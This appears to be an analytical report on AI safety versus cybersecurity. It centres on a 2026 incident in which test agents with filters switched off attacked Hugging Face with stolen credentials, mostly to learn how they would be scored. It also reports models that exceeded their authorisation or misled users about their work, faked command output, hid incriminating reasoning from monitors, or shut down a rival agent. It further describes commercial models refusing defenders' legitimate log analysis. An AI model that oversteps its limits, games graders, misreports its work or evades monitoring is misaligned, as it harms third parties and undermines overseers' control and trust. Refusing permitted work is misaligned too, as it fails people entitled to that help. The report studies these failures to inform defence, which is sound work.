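The effect of the belief was almost five times as large later in training. The late version might have become more suggestible in general, so the researchers also tested pairs of authorities that didn't include a grader, such as users and developers. Across 14 coding evaluations, in which the documents described harmless preferences such as one style of loop over another, the grader's average influence grew during training, while the balance between other authorities changed comparatively little. Deliberately training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

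These versions of o3 never reached the public, and the safety training that OpenAI normally adds might have changed the result. The trend appeared on only some tasks, and the documents affected behaviour. On the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Still, the study establishes that training for capability can unintentionally increase reward-seeking.

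The July agents fit this pattern. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed the scorer would check. A security analyst could describe each exploit they used without learning this motive.

Reward-seeking also undermines tests of how a model tends to behave. A model that looks for a grader will score well on an alignment test as long as it thinks somebody is grading, but we don't know how it will behave when it thinks nobody is. Further training may not fix this, because a model penalised for bad behaviour in one setting may learn only that graders penalise it there. Højmark and colleagues also saw models recognise the experiment as a test and choose the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

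### Tests that decide whether a model ships

Developers nevertheless act on these tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. It had built the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), which draws on English-language reports, describes two failings. The model did not stay within its limits and authorisation to the standard OpenAI requires, and on one task it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely to mislead users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI may still use the model as a starting point for further training.

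A firewall could not have led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because nothing had been attacked. Tests kept the risky model from customers, many of whom would have given it broad access and written their own, weaker rules. Saachi Jain, who leads work on safety systems at OpenAI, said only that the model hadn't fully cleared the company's threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close it came. Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë* adds that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard when a model moves from internal testing to users. A test at that point would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage there. With the Astra models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before the company's own staff can use it.

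GPT-6.1 Astra's misleading reports matter because operators act on what an agent tells them, though the reports may sound trivial next to an intrusion. If an agent doesn't disclose that a file is missing, the operator won't know to supply it or cancel the task, and may receive a report based on guesswork or never learn that the agent went looking elsewhere.

The quality of the tests limits every release decision. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Anthropic, results can change with seemingly minor choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice and the order of the options. Anthropic also warns that a model may respond well to the first message of a conversation but badly by the fifth, so single-prompt tests miss some risks.

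### What written reasoning adds to a network log

A network log records which machine contacted which, when, and how much data they exchanged. During the July attack, it might have shown a request to Hugging Face with a valid user credential, which researchers at AI companies send routinely. The agents' written reasoning was easier to interpret. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

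Such reasoning can also help identify a forbidden shortcut, which the retailer could not establish from its other records. If the agent had noted that the reporting tool was failing and planned to try an outside service instead, that would be close to proof. Reasoning can also give an earlier warning, because an agent may consider leaving its scope before it does so. Before July, OpenAI automatically monitored the reasoning of many of its coding agents and training runs, but not that of the agents in these evaluations. It now requires such monitoring for every tool-using training run and evaluation of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If responders receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

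Written reasoning is still incomplete evidence. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but acted as the grader would want in 39 to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they did so without mentioning the grader. A model can also write down a reason other than the one it acts on, as Anthropic learned from Claude's stated beliefs about the simulated internet.

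The evidence is also becoming less dependable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from such adversarial tests. Even so, if the flags in the 54,000-task simulation depended partly on written reasoning, some of the apparent halving in serious misbehaviour could be due to Astra writing down less incriminating information.

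OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit alignment beyond reading an agent's written reasoning. For now, operators have good reason to stop an agent whose reasoning is alarming, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Can anyone verify a disposition?

Many security engineers would object that a trained disposition is not a control, because testers can only sample the model's behaviour and nobody can verify the disposition itself. An engineer can check a firewall rule by inspecting it and confirming that the forbidden connection fails. Barring a flaw in the firewall, the rule then holds whatever the model does.

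Even a perfect test record cannot show that a model will never leave its scope. Suppose a model completes 54,000 test tasks without a violation, and call its true violation rate *p*. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^54,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 54,000, or 1 in 18,000. The test therefore rules out rates above 1 in 18,000 with 95% confidence. If customers then gave the model a million similar tasks a day, up to about 56 violations a day would still be consistent with the test. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use, but a reward-seeking model might not.

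METR's review of Anthropic's safety case gives this objection considerable support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. It raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of behaviour in deliberately extreme tests, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one test, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

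A central claim of the report is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment. It rates the conclusion from each source as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong about this. Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised when it was being tested could make more than one of these sources misleading, and Anthropic lists such awareness among the report's limitations.

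In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

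The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Most worryingly, the review's reassurance depends on the models' limited capability, so it weakens with each new model. The review doesn't show that security controls work either, since METR gave little credit to the safeguards around the models.

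Alignment researchers reply that access rules can't anticipate every harmful use of permitted access. An agent with 20 tools can make 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 different sequences of three calls, even ignoring differences in what the calls contain. The retailer's leak needed only two permitted calls. Forbidding everything not expressly approved blocks much of the useful work, as CapLite's low task completion showed. Some access can't be narrowed without making the job impossible. A programming agent, for example, must be able to change code, which also lets it write bad code.

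In these cases, the model's own restraint may be the only protection. A few agents on the July message board read about the attack and declined to join, although no access rule stopped them from using the same routes as the others. OpenAI would have needed nearly all of its agents to decline, but it had no test that could have shown beforehand how many would.

The objection and the reply can both be right, because they concern different parts of the risk. Expected harm depends on how often an agent leaves its scope and how much damage its access then allows. Alignment work makes agents leave their scope less often, though nobody can yet say with confidence by how much. Security controls limit the damage, but a useful agent needs enough access that it could still do a fair amount. An operator can reasonably use tests of a model's tendency to leave its scope to choose between two models for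 a job where the worst outcome is tolerable. If the worst outcome is not tolerable, METR's review is a strong reason not to grant access because of a good alignment score.

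## When do safety measures and security work get in each other's way?

An operator who can't fully trust a model's training will want both safety measures and security controls, but the two can obstruct each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, whose filters against hacking were switched off, attacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, those models' safeguards blocked the requests.

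### Refusals that stop defenders

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from an attack. The models were to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. To do this, Hugging Face had to submit many real attack commands and a large amount of malicious code. According to Hugging Face, the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker.

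The July disclosure didn't name the models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites Hugging Face's second account, which identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and says they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

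A request to explain malicious code looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or from a criminal who wants to improve the code. If a filter can use only the text of the request, making it stricter blocks more defenders and making it looser helps more attackers. Attackers can also do what Hugging Face did and download a model that has no such filter, so refusals mainly hold back those who need the most capable models.

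The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions that its author's team recently had trouble similar to Hugging Face's. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams not to assume that their response tools will work on real attacker material.

The investor David Sacks drew the broader conclusion that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He cited a developer who said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. One developer's account doesn't support so general a claim. If the American models are better at hacking, removing their refusals would give attackers capabilities they can't yet get from a model they can download. Hugging Face itself says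 that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

It advises other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen credentials and attacker data inside the company. But the company needs suitable hardware and someone who knows how to use it, and many organisations have neither.

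### Access for verified defenders

Trusted-access programmes try to provide evidence about who is making a request, which the text of the request can't provide. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to show that they work in cyber defence. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that advanced abilities should reach defenders broadly, but access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

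OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request vary with the user's level of access. A user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, to check that a repair works. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. For an approved user, it writes the attack but declines a further request to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a smaller group, builds a tool for attacking live sites and tests it by breaking into a local test service. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

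OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers defensive analysis, including incident response and the study of malware, while Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks and vulnerability research. In late November 2026, the terms treated some of OpenAI's models as follows:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
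| GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI may ask applicants for proof of identity and for details of their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. It also considers whether an applicant can strengthen security more widely. Anyone who took over an approved account would gain the same access, so OpenAI announced in May that users of its most permissive models would need phishing-resistant logins. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

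These checks reveal more about the user than about each request. The terms make users responsible for making sure they attack only systems they own or have permission to test, so a dishonest employee of an approved company remains a risk.

The programme also leaves out some honest people. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, so an independent researcher gets the same refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra as any other member of the public. Applicants must be at least 18. Approved companies can't pass their access on to customers, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that.

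Getting reduced refusals can take time, because approval isn't automatic and an approved organisation still has to switch them on. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after the breach. Blue would probably have suited the log analysis if Hugging Face had already had it. However, approval doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from retaining what a user submits, and attack logs may contain working passwords.

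This arrangement hurts small defenders most. A bank can apply in advance and keep an open-weight model ready in case the commercial one refuses. A small hospital that discovers an intruder on a Saturday has probably done neither, and will lose time finding out which tools will help.

### Tests that endanger outsiders

Developers switch off filters in cyber evaluations because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. With the filters on, a model might seem harmless until somebody found a way around them. The results help developers decide how to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, after finding that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability.

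AISI went further and gave its agents access to the open internet, partly because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI describes both choices as common practice in such tests. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic also now treats evaluation ranges as needing the same security as any other system its models run in, even if everything inside the range is fictional.

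One argument for realistic tests is that attackers look things up, download tools and rent servers, so a model that can't do these things during a test may score too low. A developer that relied on the low score might release the model with weak safeguards, which would put the public at risk.

But an open connection adds less useful realism than it seems to. Much of an agent's legitimate activity is reading and downloading, and a stored copy of software packages and web pages can support a good deal of that. A copy mainly lacks live services and real people, and testers have no right to let an agent attack either without permission. If a test has to measure deception or attacks on software suppliers, testers can build the services themselves and recruit people who agree to take part, though this costs more and the results will be somewhat less lifelike.

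Since the incidents, testers have moved towards containment, some further than others. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and it is adding detailed network controls to its hacking exercises, the only evaluations that lacked them. OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service that specific tasks need. It is putting two independent layers of network control around these workloads, so that a single failure should not open a way out, as one did with the package service in July. It is also developing tools that use its own models to test these barriers regularly.

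Live monitoring barely reduces the realism of a test, because an agent can work normally until it tries something outside its scope. AISI is building monitors that can flag or block such actions during a run. Anthropic is expanding its monitoring of test transcripts and will check its outside test builders more rigorously. OpenAI is developing a way for responders to halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once, and a way to stop runs automatically if nobody answers an alert.

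Stating the scope of an exercise takes even less work. It shouldn't make a hacking score less accurate, because the intended solution lies inside the exercise and a ban on attacking third parties doesn't make it harder to find. But in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes went outside the scope even after reading a reminder of it, so testers need the network controls as well. They also need separate tests to learn how a model behaves when nobody has stated the limits.

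Checking that a task has a solution is hard. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended solution works. The most reliable check is to have someone solve the task that way, but this would exclude unsolved tasks, which are the ones that would show progress. OpenAI accepts that some tasks in its hacking test may have no known solution. After July, such tasks seem worth keeping only under strict containment.

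Until July, outsiders bore much of the burden of realistic testing. Hugging Face's engineers and a volunteer software maintainer had to deal with tests they had never agreed to join. The new controls shift more of that burden to developers. OpenAI paused one stage of training on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company reports significant expense and delay. This division is fairer because the developer chose to build the model and run the test, but the public still bears the risk that a sealed test will underestimate what a model can do.

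### Publishing, withholding and the cryptography findings

Security researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker in private, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish. OpenAI did this with the flaws its agents had found in JFrog's package service. Publishing after a fix lets other engineers look for the same mistake, and it helps attackers mainly against people who haven't updated. Hugging Face closed the holes in its own systems before it published a detailed account of the attack, which Willison describes as a crash course in modern security methods. Attackers can also learn from the account, but they can no longer use those holes.

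This custom works for a particular flaw that somebody can repair, but not for a model that can find new flaws in many systems, because no update will remove that ability. Developers have instead restricted who can use such models, to give defenders a head start. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos first to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos warns that every ransomware gang will eventually be able to find and exploit bugs at minimal cost.

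A head start helps only organisations that can act on it in time. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an August open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. The hospitals and water plants the companies worry about may be among the slowest to repair their systems. Those without early access depend on their suppliers to find the flaws.

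Cryptography makes it harder to choose between publishing and withholding. In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish without waiting for a fix.

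Openness had clear benefits in that case. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES result is a subtle speed improvement, which is harder to verify. Computer-checked proofs can help, but experts still have to confirm that the proof states the right theorem. Willison (2026) quotes Green's further argument that the timing of public AI code-breaking is very good. The world is replacing its older encryption with post-quantum methods, which rest on different mathematical problems, and attacks published now show which of these problems deserve trust.

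In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in encryption that people already use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the weaknesses lie in long-standing mathematics behind internet encryption and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

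The usual rule of publishing after a fix is little help here because no single company can repair a mathematical weakness with an update. Every organisation that uses the affected methods has to move to new ones, which can take years. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their moves forward to the first half of 2027. Publishing the attacks before most other organisations have moved could expose those that are late.

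The US National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report relayed by Khaleej Times in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Both companies appear to be continuing. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, their statement echoed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In her essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser also favours careful disclosure and argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

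Her argument depends on how far behind the adversaries are. A pause would mostly leave defenders less informed if adversaries are a few months behind, but if they are several years behind, it could give everyone time to change their encryption before anyone had a working attack. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a strong enough model will find them without needing much luck. But both companies are at the front of the field, so this is weak evidence about everybody else. They also have a commercial interest in continuing. On balance, Goldwasser's position seems safer, because defenders can't confirm that an adversary has stopped, and someone has to keep testing the replacement methods.

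As a remedy, the companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but this may also bring back the problem Hugging Face ran into. Academic cryptographers look for such attacks to learn which methods are safe, and their requests will be hard for a filter to distinguish from a spy agency's. Unless these researchers get trusted access, the public testing Green hopes for could end up being done with weaker models or by the companies' own staff.

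For now, secrecy mostly hurts organisations that have to replace their encryption without seeing the evidence. They can't judge which of their systems are most exposed, or whether the work is urgent enough to put off other security repairs. Large technology companies can consult their own cryptographers and have begun replacing their encryption, but a town council or a small clinic has to trust the warning and wait for its software suppliers.

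## Which skills and institutions does each field bring?

An organisation that runs agents needs people who can protect its systems and people who can judge how a model will behave. These skills developed in separate professions, each with its own employers, tests and public bodies. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack, it brought in outside specialists from both professions.

### Skills by task

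If the retailer wants to put its customer-service agent back to work after the leak, it first has to work out what could go wrong. Security staff do this through threat modelling, which means listing what is worth stealing, who might want it and how they could reach it. Their list would include an email with planted instructions and a stolen password for the agent's account, but it might well omit the forbidden shortcut because that involves no attacker.

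Safety researchers could find the shortcut through evaluation design, the skill of building tests that reveal how a model behaves. They might make the reporting tool fail on purpose and count how often the agent sends customer data elsewhere. They must examine every step as well as the result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct could miss a huge mistake along the way. Tang and Saadé point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (2026) that current benchmarks mostly measure technical ability, accuracy and completed tasks, so reliability in real operations remains poorly understood.

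Next, the retailer has to decide what the agent can reach. Identity engineers control which account each person or program uses and what that account may do, and network engineers control which machines can connect. This is mostly security work, but agents don't fit its usual assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum says common login standards such as OAuth 2.0 assume predictable software and a single authenticated person or program. When one agent hands work to another, it may be unclear whose authority the second agent is using. Tang and Saadé recommend keeping records that trace each agent's actions across systems and the authority behind each one.

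Somebody then has to watch the agent. Detection engineers write rules that flag suspicious events in ordinary traffic. Safety researchers interpret the model's written reasoning, which may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. AISI was skilled at testing but wasn't monitoring its agents live when they attacked other people's software in July. It said active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*).

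Studying rare behaviour also requires statistics, because a test with no violations rules out only violation rates above a certain level. Security staff are used to acting on a single event, which is enough to justify cutting off an agent's access but not to show that one model is safer than another.

If the agent leaks data again, the retailer needs forensics, which means preserving and examining records to establish what happened. It also needs incident command, which puts one person or group in charge of assigning work and deciding what to shut down. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders terminated six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

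Removing an intruder's accounts is normally most of the work of responding to an attack, but here the research model behind most of the attack still existed. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it, and moved the saved copies into restricted storage. Finding out why the model had behaved this way required training analysis, in which safety researchers look for the tasks and rewards that strengthened a behaviour.

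### The OpenAI inquiry

CrowdStrike, a security company helping OpenAI's outside lawyers, checked OpenAI's understanding of what the agents had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and of the effects on other companies. Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents had behaved and why.

Forensic work established who had attacked Hugging Face. Both companies had identified the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. Several independent matches made coincidence very unlikely.

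Security evidence can also show whether an attack worked. During the July incident, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package server with one they controlled, in an attempt to get the test system to run it. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any workload had run the image. An agent's reasoning could explain why it had replaced the image, but only records from the machines could show whether the new one had run.

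METR's team had different evidence, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. It first checked how complete they were by randomly choosing 100 messages from the agents' board and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. The team concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that, because of gaps, the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. For example, finding 92 of the 100 actions would give a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 96%.

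METR also found that in more than 7% of the transcripts, the agent had faked the output of a command, usually as a small experiment. In one case, a command that should have made the computer pause returned instantly. Investigators can check a suspicious transcript against server logs, but the logs become less reliable once agents have administrator access, as they did at OpenAI by July 19. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board but couldn't rule it out.

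The agents' reasoning gave METR evidence of motive that network records could not provide. The most common reason METR found for agents joining the attack was to learn how the test would be scored. But METR could not have determined for Hugging Face whether the company's systems were clean. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a member of the team, explained in a post about the findings that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the planned repairs.

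A mistake by one of METR's AI assistants shows why behavioural researchers can benefit from working with a security specialist. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The assistant that wrote up the incident didn't make clear that the change was malicious. METR asked a second assistant, which suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. An experienced incident responder would probably have dismissed that suggestion, because those agents were intruders too and couldn't authorise access to somebody else's code.

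OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Yet the two groups of outsiders don't seem to have worked as one team. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside METR's task. OpenAI was apparently the only organisation with both the network evidence and the agents' reasoning, so outsiders have to rely on the company under investigation to combine them.

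### Two meanings of red teaming

In cybersecurity, a red team is a group that simulates attacks on an organisation, with written permission and agreed limits. It might send staff deceptive emails, enter a building or break into a server to reach a target such as the customer database. The people who monitor the network often don't know about the exercise, because their reaction is part of the test. The organisation learns which route worked, who noticed and how long the response took.

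In AI safety, red teaming usually means trying to make a model produce harmful text or take harmful actions. Testers may argue with it, plant instructions in what it reads or put it in a tempting situation. The results are examples of bad behaviour and often a success rate, as in Gray Swan's contests. Testers may also use a model without its normal protections. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed.

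Suppose the retailer hires both model testers and a security team. The model testers send its agent 1,000 emails with planted instructions, and the agent obeys the instructions in 12 of them (1.2%). The security team tricks an employee into revealing a password, finds the agent's database credentials in a settings file and downloads the customer table without using the agent at all. The 1.2% figure doesn't measure the risk of this kind of attack. The security team learns nothing about the agent's tendencies, so the retailer still doesn't know how often the agent takes shortcuts when nobody is attacking it.

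A hospital could read that a model "has undergone extensive red teaming" and believe that somebody has tested the hospital's own defences, when nobody has examined its network or called its security staff at night. A company could just as easily make the reverse mistake and give an agent broad access to a network that passed a test last year, even though the human testers never spent days trying every available route, as an agent might.

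The Frontier Model Forum notes that many security problems with agents still have no standard method of adversarial testing, and it wants to adapt methods from cybersecurity. A sensible exercise would combine tests from AI safety and cybersecurity. Testers could give an agent its usual permissions on copies of the real systems, send it a planted instruction, and see how far the attack gets and whether the people on duty stop it. That would measure the model, the access controls and the staff's response together.

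### Who can compel access?

Most of the bodies with these skills need a developer's permission to examine its models.

| Body | Main function | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Tests advanced models and studies their risks | None directly |
| National Cyber Security Centre (Britain) | National technical authority for cybersecurity, including AI | Advises, but is not a regulator |
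| CAISI (US) | Tests models for national security risks | None, works by voluntary agreement |
| NIST (US) | Parent of CAISI, develops standards and guidelines | None, its AI guidelines are voluntary |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (US) | Helps protect civilian government systems and critical infrastructure | Can bind civilian federal agencies, but can't demand a developer's model |
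| National Security Agency, NSA (US) | Decides which models qualify for early government review | Review is voluntary |
| METR, Apollo Research | Evaluate models and study misalignment | None, need the developer's consent |
| Irregular | Builds cyber evaluations | Only what its contracts provide |
| Frontier Model Forum | Develops shared practices for leading developers | None, the developers are its members |

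AISI has considerable influence despite lacking formal power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

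CAISI has access to the same companies, but only by agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that since May 2026 all five leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have let CAISI test models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Edwards reports that some take place in classified settings with experts from other agencies.

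In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that the NSA sets a classified threshold for which models qualify, in consultation with CISA and the National Cyber Director. The order rules out mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised its framework for testing models in August but not published it.

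The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The paper proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These already have secure facilities and aren't funded by the developers they would assess. The cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This would take time and money, but it seems a reasonable answer to the problem of secrecy, because the outside assessors could see the classified material.

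CISA does have the power to compel, but over civilian federal agencies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the June order requires CISA to issue Binding Operational Directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. CISA can use these directives to make a department repair a server, but they don't give it the right to inspect an AI model that might attack that server.

The US government can also block a model without a right to test it. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on a struggle among presidential advisers. The power to block a model is of limited use for safety if the officials who hold it don't rely on the people who understand the test results.

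Congress is considering stronger powers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced on November 10, that would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models and information about their training. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals, which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the four proposals was law in early December.

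Outside evaluators have even less to rely on. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit evaluators' access or do without them. Security companies such as CrowdStrike also work by invitation, but a company that has been hacked usually wants them to find everything. A developer may have less reason to welcome evidence that its newest model is unsafe to release.

An agreement between the White House and leading developers may make outside checks more regular. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. Because the companies will choose their own auditors, the usefulness of these checks will depend largely on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish it.

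Cybersecurity has older institutions than AI safety for sharing knowledge across companies. OWASP, a nonprofit community of software security specialists, publishes lists of common weaknesses and now covers agents. The CVE programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. For instance, a flaw in Artifactory that OpenAI's agents exploited became CVE-2026-66384. A model's tendency to act outside its assigned scope is harder to catalogue, because it varies with the instructions and often has no single fix.

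### The 2025 name changes

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better described its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a team to study criminal misuse and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

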